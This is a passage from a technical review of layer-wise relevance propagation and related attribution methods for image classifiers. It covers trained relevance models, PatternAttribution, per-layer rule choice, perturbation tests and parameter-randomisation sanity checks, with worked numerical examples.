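Montavon and colleagues compared the two models on their two-layer digit detector, which sums the outputs of 400 detection units into 100 values and feeds these to 400 more detection units. They trained a min-max model for the first layer. They trained both the network and the relevance models for 300,000 steps of gradient descent.

The trained and training-free models gave heatmaps of similar quality. The trained models conserved nearly all of the relevance, and the small gap is the fitting error. However, a near-correct total is only limited evidence of a good fit, because errors for individual neurons can cancel in a sum over 100 neurons.

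The similarity of the heatmaps is weak evidence that the constant-factor assumption is harmless, because this network used sum-pooling, for which the pooling ratio is exactly 1, and had only one layer above the neurons in question. Heatmaps that look alike can also divide relevance quite differently among the pixels of a digit. A deeper network with max-pooling would have been a harder test, but Montavon and colleagues used only the training-free model for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

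### One model per neuron or one per feature map

Their reason was the number of parameters. The digit network needed a relevance model for each of its 100 pooled values. If each model had four units, like the group it stood in for, it would need 6,272 weights from the 1,568 pixels, 1,600 weights from the upper layer's relevances and four offsets. The 100 models together would have about 788,000 parameters, compared with about 628,000 in the layer they explain. Separate models would be infeasible for a convolutional layer with 64 feature maps and 3.2 million neurons.

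Convolution could save most of this work, though this is an inference that Montavon and colleagues don't discuss. Under z⁺, a neuron's relevance depends on the upper neurons it feeds, their relevances, and the other activations those neurons receive. In a stack of convolutional layers, the connecting weights are the same at every position away from the border, so the same local values produce the same relevance wherever they occur. One model per feature map, 64 in this case, could therefore be used at all positions.

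Sharing one min-max model across positions has some complications. With a stride above 1, neighbouring neurons feed different numbers of upper neurons, so each offset in the repeating pattern might need its own model. A dense layer directly above removes the symmetry between positions because it has separate weights for each. The min-max model also doesn't take as input the other activations that receive part of the same relevance, so a shared model would have to average over them.

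Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, provide some indirect evidence on sharing parameters across positions. They trained the backward pass by inserting a small adjustable module at each nonlinear layer to change the gradient. One version used a single parameter per channel at all positions, and the other used a separate parameter for every position. They used the second for their main measurements, but report that the shared version also improved results significantly. When they tried an ordinary convolution as the module, which also mixes channels and neighbouring positions, the maps became meaningless. They suspect that it altered the gradients so much that the result was no longer related to the network.

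To train their modules, the researchers multiply the image by its modified gradient to score each pixel. The training rewards a large drop in the network's prediction when the highest-scoring pixels are hidden, and a rise when the most negative pixels are hidden. A further term limits how much of the image the masks can hide. The researchers repeat this optimisation for every image, which takes about three seconds per image for VGG-16 on one graphics card. The modules do not approximate a relevance function. They have no relevance targets, and nothing makes the pixel scores add up to the output.

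On ImageNet, their maps did best in a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures the change in output. The training optimises something close to this measure, so a good score is unsurprising. Their maps also did well on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, in a test that retrains the network after removing the pixels and so depends less on the training objective.

### Signal and distractor

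The second way to learn from data concerns the direction in which the search for a root moves. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, begin with a linear model so simple that the right explanation seems obvious. Each input has two values:

x = (y + d, d)

Here y is the quantity the model has to recover, and d is an unrelated disturbance that affects both inputs. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly, because subtracting the second input from the first removes d. The signal is (y, 0), the part of the input that carries y, and the distractor is the remainder, (d, d).

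Suppose y = 1 and d = 5, so the input is (6, 5). Gradient×input gives the relevances (6, −5), which add up to the output of 1, but the distractor accounts for nearly all of their magnitude. The w² rule gives (0.5, 0.5), although the second input contains no information about y. Kindermans and colleagues want (1, 0), the signal multiplied by the weights.

The z⁺ rule happens to give this answer when the inputs are positive, because only the first weight is positive. But the same weights also recover y from inputs of the form

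x = (d, d − y)

Now only the second input carries the signal. For y = 1 and d = 5, the input is (5, 4), and z⁺ assigns all the relevance to the first input, which contains only the disturbance. In general, no rule based only on the weights and the current input can be right in both cases, because the cases differ in how the data arise. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that one has to learn the signal direction from data.

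In deep Taylor decomposition, the root point is the input with the signal removed, so choosing a root means estimating the distractor. In the first example, the root is (5, 5), the same input with y set to zero. This corresponds to the photograph with the building blurred out.

### Learning the search direction

PatternAttribution, the method that Kindermans and colleagues propose, estimates a signal direction v for each neuron and uses it as the search direction. Let z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ be the neuron's weighted sum. The estimated signal in input i is vᵢz, and the remainder, xᵢ − vᵢz, is the estimated distractor. If the distractor contains no information about the output, its covariance with z should be zero for every input. Solving for the direction gives

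vᵢ = cov(xᵢ, z) / var(z)

In the first example, z equals y, which is unrelated to d, so the covariance with z is var(y) for the first input and zero for the second. This gives the desired answer, v = (1, 0). In the other example, v = (0, −1), and multiplying by the weights gives the desired answer, (0, 1).

The products vᵢwᵢ add up to 1 because Σᵢ wᵢ·cov(xᵢ, z) is the variance of z. Input i receives the share vᵢwᵢ of the neuron's relevance, so the method conserves relevance. The shares can be negative.

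The kernel (2, −1) from the three-pixel network shows what the data contribute. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels vary equally across the training images, with a correlation of c. The formula then gives

v = (2 − c, 2c − 1) / (5 − 4c)

The table shows how h₁ = 3 is divided at the image (2, 1, 1) for three correlations.

| Correlation of the pixels | Learned direction | Root for h₁ (pixels 1 and 2) | Relevance of pixels 1 and 2 |
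|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.8, 1.6) | (2.4, 0.6) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 0.9 | (0.79, 0.57) | (−0.36, −0.71) | (4.71, −1.71) |

With uncorrelated pixels, the learned direction reproduces the w² rule, and with a correlation of 0.5 it reproduces z⁺. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually strongly correlated, which is closer to the last row. In that row the root has negative pixel values, which no image can have if black is zero. PatternAttribution drops the requirement that the root be a possible image, but it uses the data to choose among the many possible directions.

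A neuron with a ReLU needs a further step. The ReLU discards negative sums, so the weights only have to cancel the distractor in images that activate the neuron. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate directions for positive and negative sums. For active neurons, with E₊ denoting an average over images where z is positive and E an average over all images, the direction is

vᵢ = (E₊[xᵢz] − E₊[xᵢ]·E[z]) / (E₊[z²] − E₊[z]·E[z])

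They say that this formula reduces to the covariance formula when input and output are linearly related, and so also solves the introductory example. This follows from the algebra only if the distractor averages zero. For example, if x = (y + d, d), with y spread evenly between −1 and 1 and d averaging 1, this formula gives v = (2.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 0), and the second input receives a negative share. This could matter in hidden layers, where activations after a ReLU are never negative and so rarely average zero.

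### Results on VGG-16

To compare directions without knowing the true signal, Kindermans and colleagues test how well the estimated distractor predicts the neuron's output. Writing ŝᵢ for the estimated signal, their measure is

ρ = 1 − max corr(z, Σᵢ tᵢ(xᵢ − ŝᵢ))

where the maximum is over all choices of the coefficients tᵢ. A good estimate leaves nothing in the distractor that predicts the output, so ρ is close to 1. In the introductory example, if y and d have equal variance, the w² direction scores 0.55 and the learned direction scores 1.

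An estimate that treats the whole input as signal also gets a high ρ, because the distractor it leaves is empty and cannot predict anything. Gradient×input uses this estimate, which Kindermans and colleagues criticise for including the distractor. A high ρ is therefore meaningful only among methods that must describe the signal with a single direction, or with one direction for each sign of z.

They learned directions for every layer of VGG-16 from half of the ImageNet training images, fitted the coefficients tᵢ on the other half, and measured ρ on the 50,000 validation images. Random directions removed almost no correlation. The weight direction, which w² uses, worked somewhat in the first layer but was little better than random in higher layers. Both learned directions removed much more correlation. The two performed about equally in all but one convolutional layer, and the version for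 ReLUs did best in the dense layers.

A second test evaluated whole heatmaps. The researchers divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them, about 16% of the image, with their average colour, starting with the most relevant. The prediction fell fastest with the ReLU version of PatternAttribution, by a large margin. Gradient×input came next, slightly ahead of w². The covariance formula beat only a random order.

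The two tests thus rank the covariance formula and w² in opposite orders. Good directions for individual neurons don't guarantee a good heatmap, perhaps because small errors build up over 16 layers. The comparison left out z⁺, the usual rule for hidden layers and the one Montavon and colleagues recommend, so it shows only that learning can beat gradient×input and w².

Learning the directions took three to four hours on four GPUs. Each explanation then requires one backward pass with modified weights. Each direction has the same shape as its weights, so a convolutional layer needs only one direction per kernel, used at every position. In the iNNvestigate software library, described in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), the user supplies the stored directions along with the network. Anyone who retrains the network has to estimate the directions again.

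PatternAttribution learns how to divide a neuron's relevance but still passes that relevance down through the layers as the training-free model does. The min-max model learns how much relevance there is to divide but uses a fixed rule to divide it. In principle, one could combine the two methods.

### Whether cancelled inputs deserve relevance

The case for PatternAttribution depends on the view that an input that only cancels a disturbance should get no relevance. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, take the same view and call such inputs suppressors. Their example is a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a sensor on an unaffected region to subtract noise. A heatmap that highlights both regions could lead a doctor to look for disease in the wrong place.

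An engineer might instead want a heatmap that includes the noise sensor, because the model's predictions fail if the sensor does. In the example with input (6, 5), setting the second value to zero raises the output from 1 to 6. A heatmap of (1, 0) shows where the information about y is but leaves out an input that the model needs. Both kinds of heatmap are reasonable, and users have to know which kind they are looking at. Because PatternAttribution also depends on the training images, it is particularly important to check that randomising the network's weights still changes its maps.

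PatternAttribution has trouble with nonlinear tasks even when judged by its own aims. Gjølbye and colleagues cite its previously reported weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images in which block shapes determine the class and the correct pixels are known. Smoothed background noise makes some of the other pixels act as suppressors. In one task, the class depends on the combination of two shapes, so neither shape is informative alone.

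Their alternative, PatternLocal, does not propagate relevance through layers. It first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, using an existing method. It then computes the covariance between each input and the linear model's output, giving nearby training examples more weight. In their three-input example, the inputs are (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d) and the class depends on the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier uses

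(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

Its slope for the third input is s₁ − s₂, so gradient methods usually give the suppressor some importance. The covariance step reduces this importance to zero.

That calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. If the weighting is very narrow, the nearby examples vary about equally in every direction, and the covariance step returns the original slopes with the suppressor included. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to show how the inputs vary together but narrow enough for the linear model to hold. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned such settings on validation images and found that PatternLocal produced fewer false positives than the comparison methods on the benchmark's nonlinear tasks.

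### Trained relevance models in recent work

Trained relevance models seem to have had few successors. By the time of the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the standard description used a simple model that depends only on local activations, unlike the min-max model, which also takes input from the upper layers. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tunes existing rules or derives new ones.

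The most similar recent work is *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the LRP formulas and uses an evolutionary search to find a parameter value for each layer of VGG-16, based on 64 images. The search tries many settings and keeps those that score well on a chosen measure of heatmap quality, without comparing predicted relevance with a target. With the αβ rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, the tuned heatmaps (average sensitivity 0.27) changed much less under small input changes than those of LRP-0 (1.16).

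Their faithfulness results are harder to interpret. They define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report an average of 1.46 for the tuned rule, so the reported numbers cannot come from the stated formula alone. Their only LRP baseline used LRP-0 in every layer, so the gain over a carefully chosen set of rules is unknown.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives rules from game theory instead. Two players move backward through the network from the output, and a neuron's relevance depends on how often their paths reach it, with paths through negative weights counting for the opponent. One version of the game reproduces the whole αβ family, including z⁺, and changing the players' strategies gives new rules. Gibaru and Nyiri derive rules from an optimisation problem that requires relevance to be conserved and keeps it as close as possible to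 a reference flow through the network. Neither approach fits a relevance function to data, and the user still has to choose the strategies or the reference flow.

In applied work, people still choose the rules by hand. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a simple model of atmospheric convection, treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that researchers should justify.

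## Choosing propagation rules for each layer of a real network

To explain a trained image classifier, the user picks one class score, usually the raw output before the softmax, and needs a propagation rule for every layer between that score and the pixels. Several rules are available for each convolutional layer, but the derivations do not cover some layers.

### The 2015 recipe

On CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, Montavon and colleagues used the zᴮ rule at the pixels and the z⁺ rule in every layer above. They assigned a share of the relevance to positive biases and skipped the normalisation layers. They then summed each pixel's relevance over the red, green and blue channels.

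The bounds in the zᴮ rule have to match the preprocessing. ImageNet preprocessing usually subtracts 0.485 from the red channel and divides by 0.229, so red values range from about −2.12 to 2.25. With bounds of 0 and 1, the rule could produce negative relevances.

CaffeNet and GoogLeNet gave similar heatmaps, but GoogLeNet's had more relevance on the objects, which Montavon and colleagues attribute to its higher accuracy. In an enlarged picture of a volcano, relevance lay on both sides of the outline, which is plausible because detecting an edge requires pixels on both sides. The enlargement also showed the spacing of the first layer's kernel positions, which is four pixels in CaffeNet and two in GoogLeNet. Some of the fine texture in a heatmap therefore comes from the architecture rather than the photograph.

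Montavon and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their method needs no hyperparameter tuning. Later practice gave this up.

### Different rules at different depths

The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions, which help to separate the classes near the output. Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons with activations 4, 2 and 1. The cat score is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 and the dog score is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. LRP-0 assigns the neurons relevances of (4, 2, −1) for cat and (4, −2, 1) for dog, which shows that the second neuron lowers the dog score. The z⁺ rule assigns (3.33, 1.67, 0) and (2.4, 0, 0.6), so only the neurons that raise a score receive relevance for it.

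The 2019 overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* discusses how to choose a rule for each layer. For the classifier VGG-16, it combines LRP-0 near the output, LRP-ε in the middle, LRP-γ in the lower layers and zᴮ at the pixels.

LRP-ε is useful in the middle layers because contributions there often cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9.9 and has a relevance of 0.1. LRP-0 passes down relevances of 10 and −9.9. Adding ε = 0.25 to the denominator shrinks these to about 2.86 and −2.83. A neuron with a weighted sum of 10 loses only 2.4% of its relevance, so the rule mainly suppresses large relevances that nearly cancel. In the lower layers, LRP-γ spreads relevance over a whole feature, which makes the heatmap easier to read.

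The overview's evidence for the composite was a visual comparison of heatmaps for a photograph of a castle. The composite's heatmap looked better than those made by using a single rule in every layer. LRP-0 gave a noisy heatmap, LRP-ε gave a sparse one, and LRP-γ also highlighted a lamp post.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2020) noted in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that people had come to use different rules at different depths by looking at heatmaps. They measured the effect and found that these composites placed more relevance on the object and distinguished better between classes. The result for classes is stronger evidence because a network may rely on an object's surroundings, but a heatmap should always depend on which class's score it explains.

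### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks rescale each channel after a convolution. If z is the weighted sum, batch normalisation computes

y = s·(z − μ)/σ + t

where training sets the scale s and the shift t. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current batch of images during training, but they are fixed afterwards. In a trained network, one can therefore merge the layer into the convolution before it by changing the weights and bias:

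w′ = s·w/σ

b′ = s·(b − μ)/σ + t

The merged network computes the same function as the original, but a propagation rule can give a different heatmap for each. The neuron with kernel (2, −1) and pixels 2 and 1 has a weighted sum of 3. If batch normalisation subtracts 5 and multiplies by −1, the result is 2. The merged neuron computes 5 − 2x₁ + x₂, so brightening the first pixel lowers the neuron's activation. Skipping the normalisation and applying z⁺ to the original kernel gives the first pixel all 2 units of relevance. Applying z⁺ to the merged weights gives it none, and instead gives 0.33 to the second pixel and 1.67 to the bias.

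The normalisation layers in CaffeNet and GoogLeNet only divide activations by a positive number, so skipping them cannot reverse a sign. Batch normalisation became common later. Hui and Binder (2019), in *BatchNorm Decomposition for Deep Neural Network Interpretation*, found that several intuitive choices among the published rules performed poorly on batch normalisation layers in widely used networks, and proposed a rule specifically for them.

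Merging avoids the need for a separate rule but is not always straightforward. In DenseNet, one layer's output feeds several later normalisation layers, each with its own constants, so no single set of merged weights works for all of them. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) presents ways to restructure such networks without changing the function they compute.

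### Max-pooling, residual sums and negative activations

If a max-pooling window passes all its relevance to its largest neuron, the heatmap can change abruptly when another neuron becomes the largest. In Gibaru and Nyiri's noise test on VGG-16, tiny noise switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLUs on or off, but it changed the largest neuron in 2,785 of about 1.5 million pooling windows, a much higher rate. Yet the z⁺ heatmap barely changed, perhaps because neighbouring neurons in a window share most of their receptive fields and pass relevance to nearly the same pixels.

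A residual network adds a skip connection to a layer's output, so relevance must also be divided between these two branches. If the branches carry 5 and −4.9, LRP-0 multiplies the relevance by 50 for the first and by −49 for the second. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, instead split the relevance explicitly where the branches meet, keeping the total unchanged.

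The z⁺ rule has a different problem with these sums. In networks with negative activations, both branches may be negative, for example −1 and −3. No positive contribution can then receive the relevance, so all of it is lost. One remedy is to divide the relevance in proportion to the negative contributions, which would give the branches one quarter and three quarters.

Negative activations also change which contributions are positive. An activation of −2 with a weight of −1.5 contributes 3 to the neuron above. The usual formula for z⁺ selects contributions by the sign of the weight alone, so it would omit this one. Code for networks with negative activations has to test the sign of the product of activation and weight.

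### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Researchers have no record of which pixels a classifier relied on, so they usually compare rules by altering the image. They remove pixels or patches in order of relevance, as Kindermans and colleagues did, and record the classifier's score after each step. With a good heatmap, the score should fall quickly if the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly if the least relevant are removed first. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) measures this difference.

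For example, in the three-pixel network with sum-pooling, gradient×input assigns the pixels the relevances (4, 1, −1). The table shows the output as each pixel in turn goes to zero.

| Pixels set to zero | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The average difference is 2. The heatmaps from w², z⁺ and zᴮ with bounds of 0 and 2 rank the pixels in the same order, so they also score 2. The test uses only the ranking, so it cannot show whether the third pixel's relevance should be positive, negative or zero. With bounds of 0 and 10, zᴮ ranks the second pixel highest and scores 0.75. The lower score does not show that the wider bounds are wrong, because the test compares every pixel with black, while zᴮ compares pixels that have negative weights with the brightest value.

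A common objection is that the altered images are unlike the training data. A classifier that has never seen a photograph with black squares may lose confidence because of the squares themselves. Blurring the patches makes them less conspicuous but doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting one curve from the other removes the effect of damage that both orders cause equally, and in Gibaru and Nyiri's experiments a random order scored −0.001, close to the expected zero. But the two orders can also damage the image differently, because the most relevant patches often form one block over the object while the least relevant are scattered around it.

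Researchers can also retrain the network on altered images so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. However, the retrained network has different weights and may rely on different pixels from the network the heatmap was meant to explain.

### Rules as solutions of an entropy problem

Gibaru and Nyiri set up their optimisation problem by treating relevance as a flow through the network. A flow is admissible if it starts with the score to be explained and if every hidden neuron passes on exactly what it receives. Many flows satisfy this, so they also need a reference, which is a number ρⱼₖ for the connection between a lower neuron j and an upper neuron k. The reference determines the shares

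Kⱼₖ = ρⱼₖ / Σᵢ ρᵢₖ

If the reference and the flow are non-negative, the quantity to minimise is

H = Σₖ Rₖ · Σⱼ qⱼₖ log(qⱼₖ / Kⱼₖ)

where qⱼₖ is the fraction of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j. The inner sum is the relative entropy between the actual shares and the reference shares. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise.

In the two-layer example network, the output neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives activations of 3 and 1. If the reference consists of the positive contributions, the reference shares are 3/4 and 1/4. Dividing the relevance equally gives H ≈ 0.29. Dividing it into 1.5 and 0.5 gives H = 0, so the z⁺ rule is the solution.

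For LRP-0, the reference is the signed contributions. Shares such as 2 and −1 are not proportions, so Gibaru and Nyiri extend the formula by comparing absolute values and adding a condition on the signs. Their theorem then covers LRP-0, z⁺ and the αβ rule, and each is the only admissible flow for which H is zero.

The theorem doesn't select one of these rules, because the solution depends on the reference. If the reference in the example gives both connections the same number, the equal split becomes the solution and z⁺ has H ≈ 0.26. The w² rule is the solution if the reference consists of squared weights, and a suitable reference also yields a rule that ignores the weights and divides relevance equally among all active inputs. The minimum is zero in every case, so we can't use H to rank the references. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the principle does not identify a canonical reference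 or guarantee a faithful explanation. We have to choose a reference instead of a rule, much as we have to choose a root point in deep Taylor decomposition.

Other general frameworks also leave the choice of propagation rule to the user. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevance of any group of neurons, including groups that span several layers, as the sum of the relevance of all paths through them. It allows any propagation method that conserves relevance.

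### New rules from the entropy formulation

The optimisation problem is useful for finding rules that fail to conserve relevance. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1 doubles the relevance of positive contributions and subtracts the excess from negative ones. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the excess remains. In one of Gibaru and Nyiri's examples, such a neuron receives 12 units and passes on 24, and the inputs end up with 18 units although the output is 6. Their corrected version, LRPN, uses only the contributions that exist at such a neuron, so the inputs receive 6.

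LRPN also lets α and β differ between neurons. In the activity-weighted version, α is the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and β is 1 − α. Gibaru and Nyiri relate this to Hebb's principle, the theory that learning strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. They limit the analogy to how a neuron divides its relevance, since no weights change.

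In the three-pixel network, the activity-weighted rule gives more relevance to a pixel that lowers the output than to one that raises it. The neuron h₁ = 3 has the largest activation, so its α is 1 and the first pixel receives all 3 units of relevance. For h₂ = 1, α is 1/3, so the second pixel, which excites h₂, receives 0.33, and the third pixel, which inhibits it, receives 0.67. The resulting heatmap, (3, 0.33, 0.67), is positive and sums to 4, but the third pixel has twice the relevance of the second. Under this rule, positive relevance does not necessarily mean that a pixel supports the class.

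Another variant, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation (SRP), compares the flow with the reference on every connection at once, instead of comparing the shares at each neuron. Suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The z⁺ rule uses only the last layer's contributions to split the relevance, so it sends 4 units through the first neuron. SRP uses the contributions in both layers and sends 3.33 units.

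SRP also depends on how the network represents its function. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's activation by nine and dividing its outgoing weight by nine leaves the output unchanged for every positive input. However, SRP now sends 4.29 units through that neuron, while z⁺ still sends 4. Training can produce many such scalings, so this sensitivity is hard to justify in an explanation.

### Six rules on VGG-16

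Gibaru and Nyiri compared six rules on VGG-16. They applied each rule to every layer except max-pooling, where all relevance went to the largest neuron. They measured ABPC by blurring patches of 16 × 16 pixels in 200 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They measured localisation as the share of absolute relevance that fell on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs. SRP₁ is a version of SRP whose reference also contains negative contributions.

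| Rule | ABPC | Share on the animal | Share left to biases | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 | 92% | 0.76 |
| z⁺ | 0.431 | 0.816 | 16% | 1.00 |
| LRPN, α = 2 and β = −1 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 32% | 1.00 |
| LRPN, activity-weighted | 0.419 | 0.785 | 10% | 1.00 |
| SRP | 0.329 | 0.642 | 9% | 1.00 |
| SRP₁ | 0.427 | 0.820 | 40% | 1.00 |

All six conserved the score only if the biases' share is counted. Under LRP-0, which equals gradient×input in this network, the pixels received 8% of the score. About half the relevance in its heatmaps was negative, and the signs alternated from pixel to pixel. Because the test ranks patches by their total relevance, much of the positive and negative relevance cancelled out within each patch. LRP-0's low ABPC therefore applies to 256-pixel patches, and a test on single pixels might give a different result.

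SRP followed edges and textures and localised little better than chance, since the animals covered 58% of the image on average. It took 22 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 for z⁺. SRP₁ took 93 seconds and still scored slightly below z⁺ on ABPC.

The last column measures class dependence. For 50 photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri computed one heatmap for the predicted class and another for the class with the second-highest score, then correlated the rankings of the pixels by absolute relevance. For every rule except LRP-0, the correlation rounds to 1.00, so the two heatmaps rank the pixels almost identically. They explain that the choice of class enters these rules only through the output layer. Below that layer, every neuron divides its relevance in the same proportions whichever class is explained. LRP-0 also uses the same proportions for both classes, but it keeps the signs and large cancelling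 terms that make its result equal to the class's gradient times the input.

This limits what a high ABPC can show. A heatmap that shows where the main object is will have a high ABPC, because blurring the object lowers the score of its class. The z⁺ heatmaps have one of the two highest ABPCs in the table, but they barely distinguish the winning class from the runner-up, so they would explain little about why the network chose one dog breed over another.

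Because the correlation uses absolute relevances, it also cannot distinguish a heatmap from its negative. This matters for LRPN with β = −1, where a difference between classes could appear as a change of sign.

The comparison did not include the composites that practitioners use, so it does not show whether LRP-0 in the upper layers would restore class dependence. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that composites distinguished better between classes. But LRPN with β = −1 also uses the output layer's negative weights and still reached 1.00, so including negative weights in that layer alone is probably not enough.

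For rules with non-negative shares, one can also compute how much of a hidden neuron's relevance goes to a given part of the image. Gibaru and Nyiri did this for the heads and bodies of cats and dogs. With z⁺, the head had a median of 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. The ten most important channels for the head and the ten for the body typically had only three in common. Gibaru and Nyiri say that these figures describe how relevance flows under the chosen rule and are not a causal test. Switching off the 24 channels and measuring the change in the score would be such a test.

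### ConvNeXt-Tiny and negative hidden values

The same rules behaved differently on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional classifier. It has residual sums and layer normalisation, and it uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that lets small negative values through. Layer normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from the current image, so it cannot be merged into the weights in advance. Gibaru and Nyiri fixed the standard deviation at its value for the image and treated the rest of the layer as linear.

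The z⁺ rule lost a median of 45% of the score, at residual sums where both branches were negative. LRPN with α = 1 and β = 0 is the same rule with a fallback to the negative contributions, and it lost nothing. LRPN with α = 2 and β = −1 conserved the total, but the absolute values of its relevances added up to a median of 21 times the score. At a neuron with contributions of both signs, this rule turns one unit of relevance into two positive units and one negative unit, and these amounts can grow from layer to layer.

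The activity-weighted rule had the highest ABPC, 0.249, compared with 0.216 for LRPN with weights of 1 and 0. In another test, the researchers kept only the most relevant 10% of pixels and replaced the rest with a blurred copy of the image. The network still recognised the class in 47% of the photographs with the activity-weighted rule and 41% with the other rule. Since activations can be negative here, the researchers also rescaled them to between 0 and 1 in each layer, which raised the figure to 53%.

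LRP-0 also reached 0.216, although it had been far behind on VGG-16. It no longer equals gradient×input in this network, mainly because of the GELUs and the fixed standard deviations. Gradient×input scored only 0.063. The ranking of rules therefore does not carry over from one architecture to the next, and the activity-weighted rule's lead was measured on one network and 200 photographs.

### Searching for the best settings

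If the best rule depends on the network, one could search for it. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights. With five candidate rules for each, there are about 153 billion combinations. Grouping the layers into four blocks, each with a single rule, reduces this to 625. Testing each combination also takes a lot of computation. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 × 16, so computing both perturbation curves patch by patch takes about 392 forward passes. For 200 images and 625 combinations, the total is about 49 million passes.

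Pahde and colleagues built a framework for evaluating explanations on standard image datasets and a visual question-answering benchmark. They used it to measure the effect of restructuring batch normalisation, and then to search for good hyperparameters. This is better than choosing rules by eye because it makes the choice explicit and repeatable.

The result of the search still depends on how quality is defined. On VGG-16, optimising for ABPC would lead to z⁺ or LRPN with α = 2, optimising for localisation to LRPN with α = 2, and optimising for class dependence to LRP-0. If the settings are chosen to maximise ABPC, it cannot then serve as independent evidence for them, so one would at least want to test them on other images and with a different measure.

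### Rules for arbitrary computation graphs

Programmers usually build a network from modules, such as a convolution or an attention layer, and LRP software attaches a rule to each type of module, so every new type needs a new rule. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, attach rules to elementary tensor operations instead, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their software, DynamicLRP, follows the computation graph that PyTorch already builds to calculate gradients.

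That graph does not store everything LRP needs. For example, PyTorch does not keep a and b after computing a + b, because the derivative is 1 with respect to both, but a propagation rule needs their values to divide the relevance. When values are missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation whose output it can recover. It then repeats the intermediate operations to reconstruct the missing values, divides the relevance and passes it through the postponed steps.

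Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures, including language and audio models. On VGG, they report an ABPC of 1.77, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation. These values are not comparable with the 0.431 for z⁺ in Gibaru and Nyiri's experiments, because the scale of ABPC depends on the method of removing pixels and the score recorded.

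Software with high coverage has a rule for nearly every operation, but those rules may not be good. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two terms. For the output neuron of the example network, 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, the result depends on the order of the additions. If the program adds 3 and 1 first, the two activations receive relevances of 1 and 0.33. If it adds 1 and −2 first, they receive 1.5 and 0.17. Both programs compute the same function, so the heatmap can depend on how the programmer wrote the code.

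## Checking whether a relevance map depends on the model

Suppose someone runs an edge detector on a photograph of a cat and rescales the result so that it sums to a classifier's score for "cat". This heatmap has no negative values and conserves the score, so it meets Montavon and colleagues' conditions for consistency. It also outlines the cat, but the score is the only information it contains about the network.

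In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps from several published methods with the output of an edge detector, and some looked strikingly similar. They warn that people may mistake highlighted edges for the reason behind a prediction. The experiments on deep Taylor decomposition relied largely on visual judgement, which can't rule out this mistake. A more direct check is to change the network, or the class being explained, and see whether the heatmap changes.

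### Replacing learned weights with random ones

A parameter-randomisation test compares two heatmaps of the same image, one from the trained network and one computed after some or all of its weights are replaced with random values. Random weights destroy what the network learned, so a heatmap that explains learned behaviour should change substantially. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked towards the input, randomising one more block at each step, which took 17 steps for the classifier Inception v3. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

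A related test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what distinguishes the classes, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient maps changed in all of these tests. Guided backpropagation did much worse. It passes the gradient back through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

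For gradient×input, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. When they ranked pixels by signed relevance, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the heatmaps remained similar, and a bird was still recognisable after they randomised several blocks. Multiplying by the input preserves much of the image whatever the gradient is. A black pixel with the value zero gets zero relevance from every network. The same applies to LRP-0, which equals gradient×input in ReLU networks.

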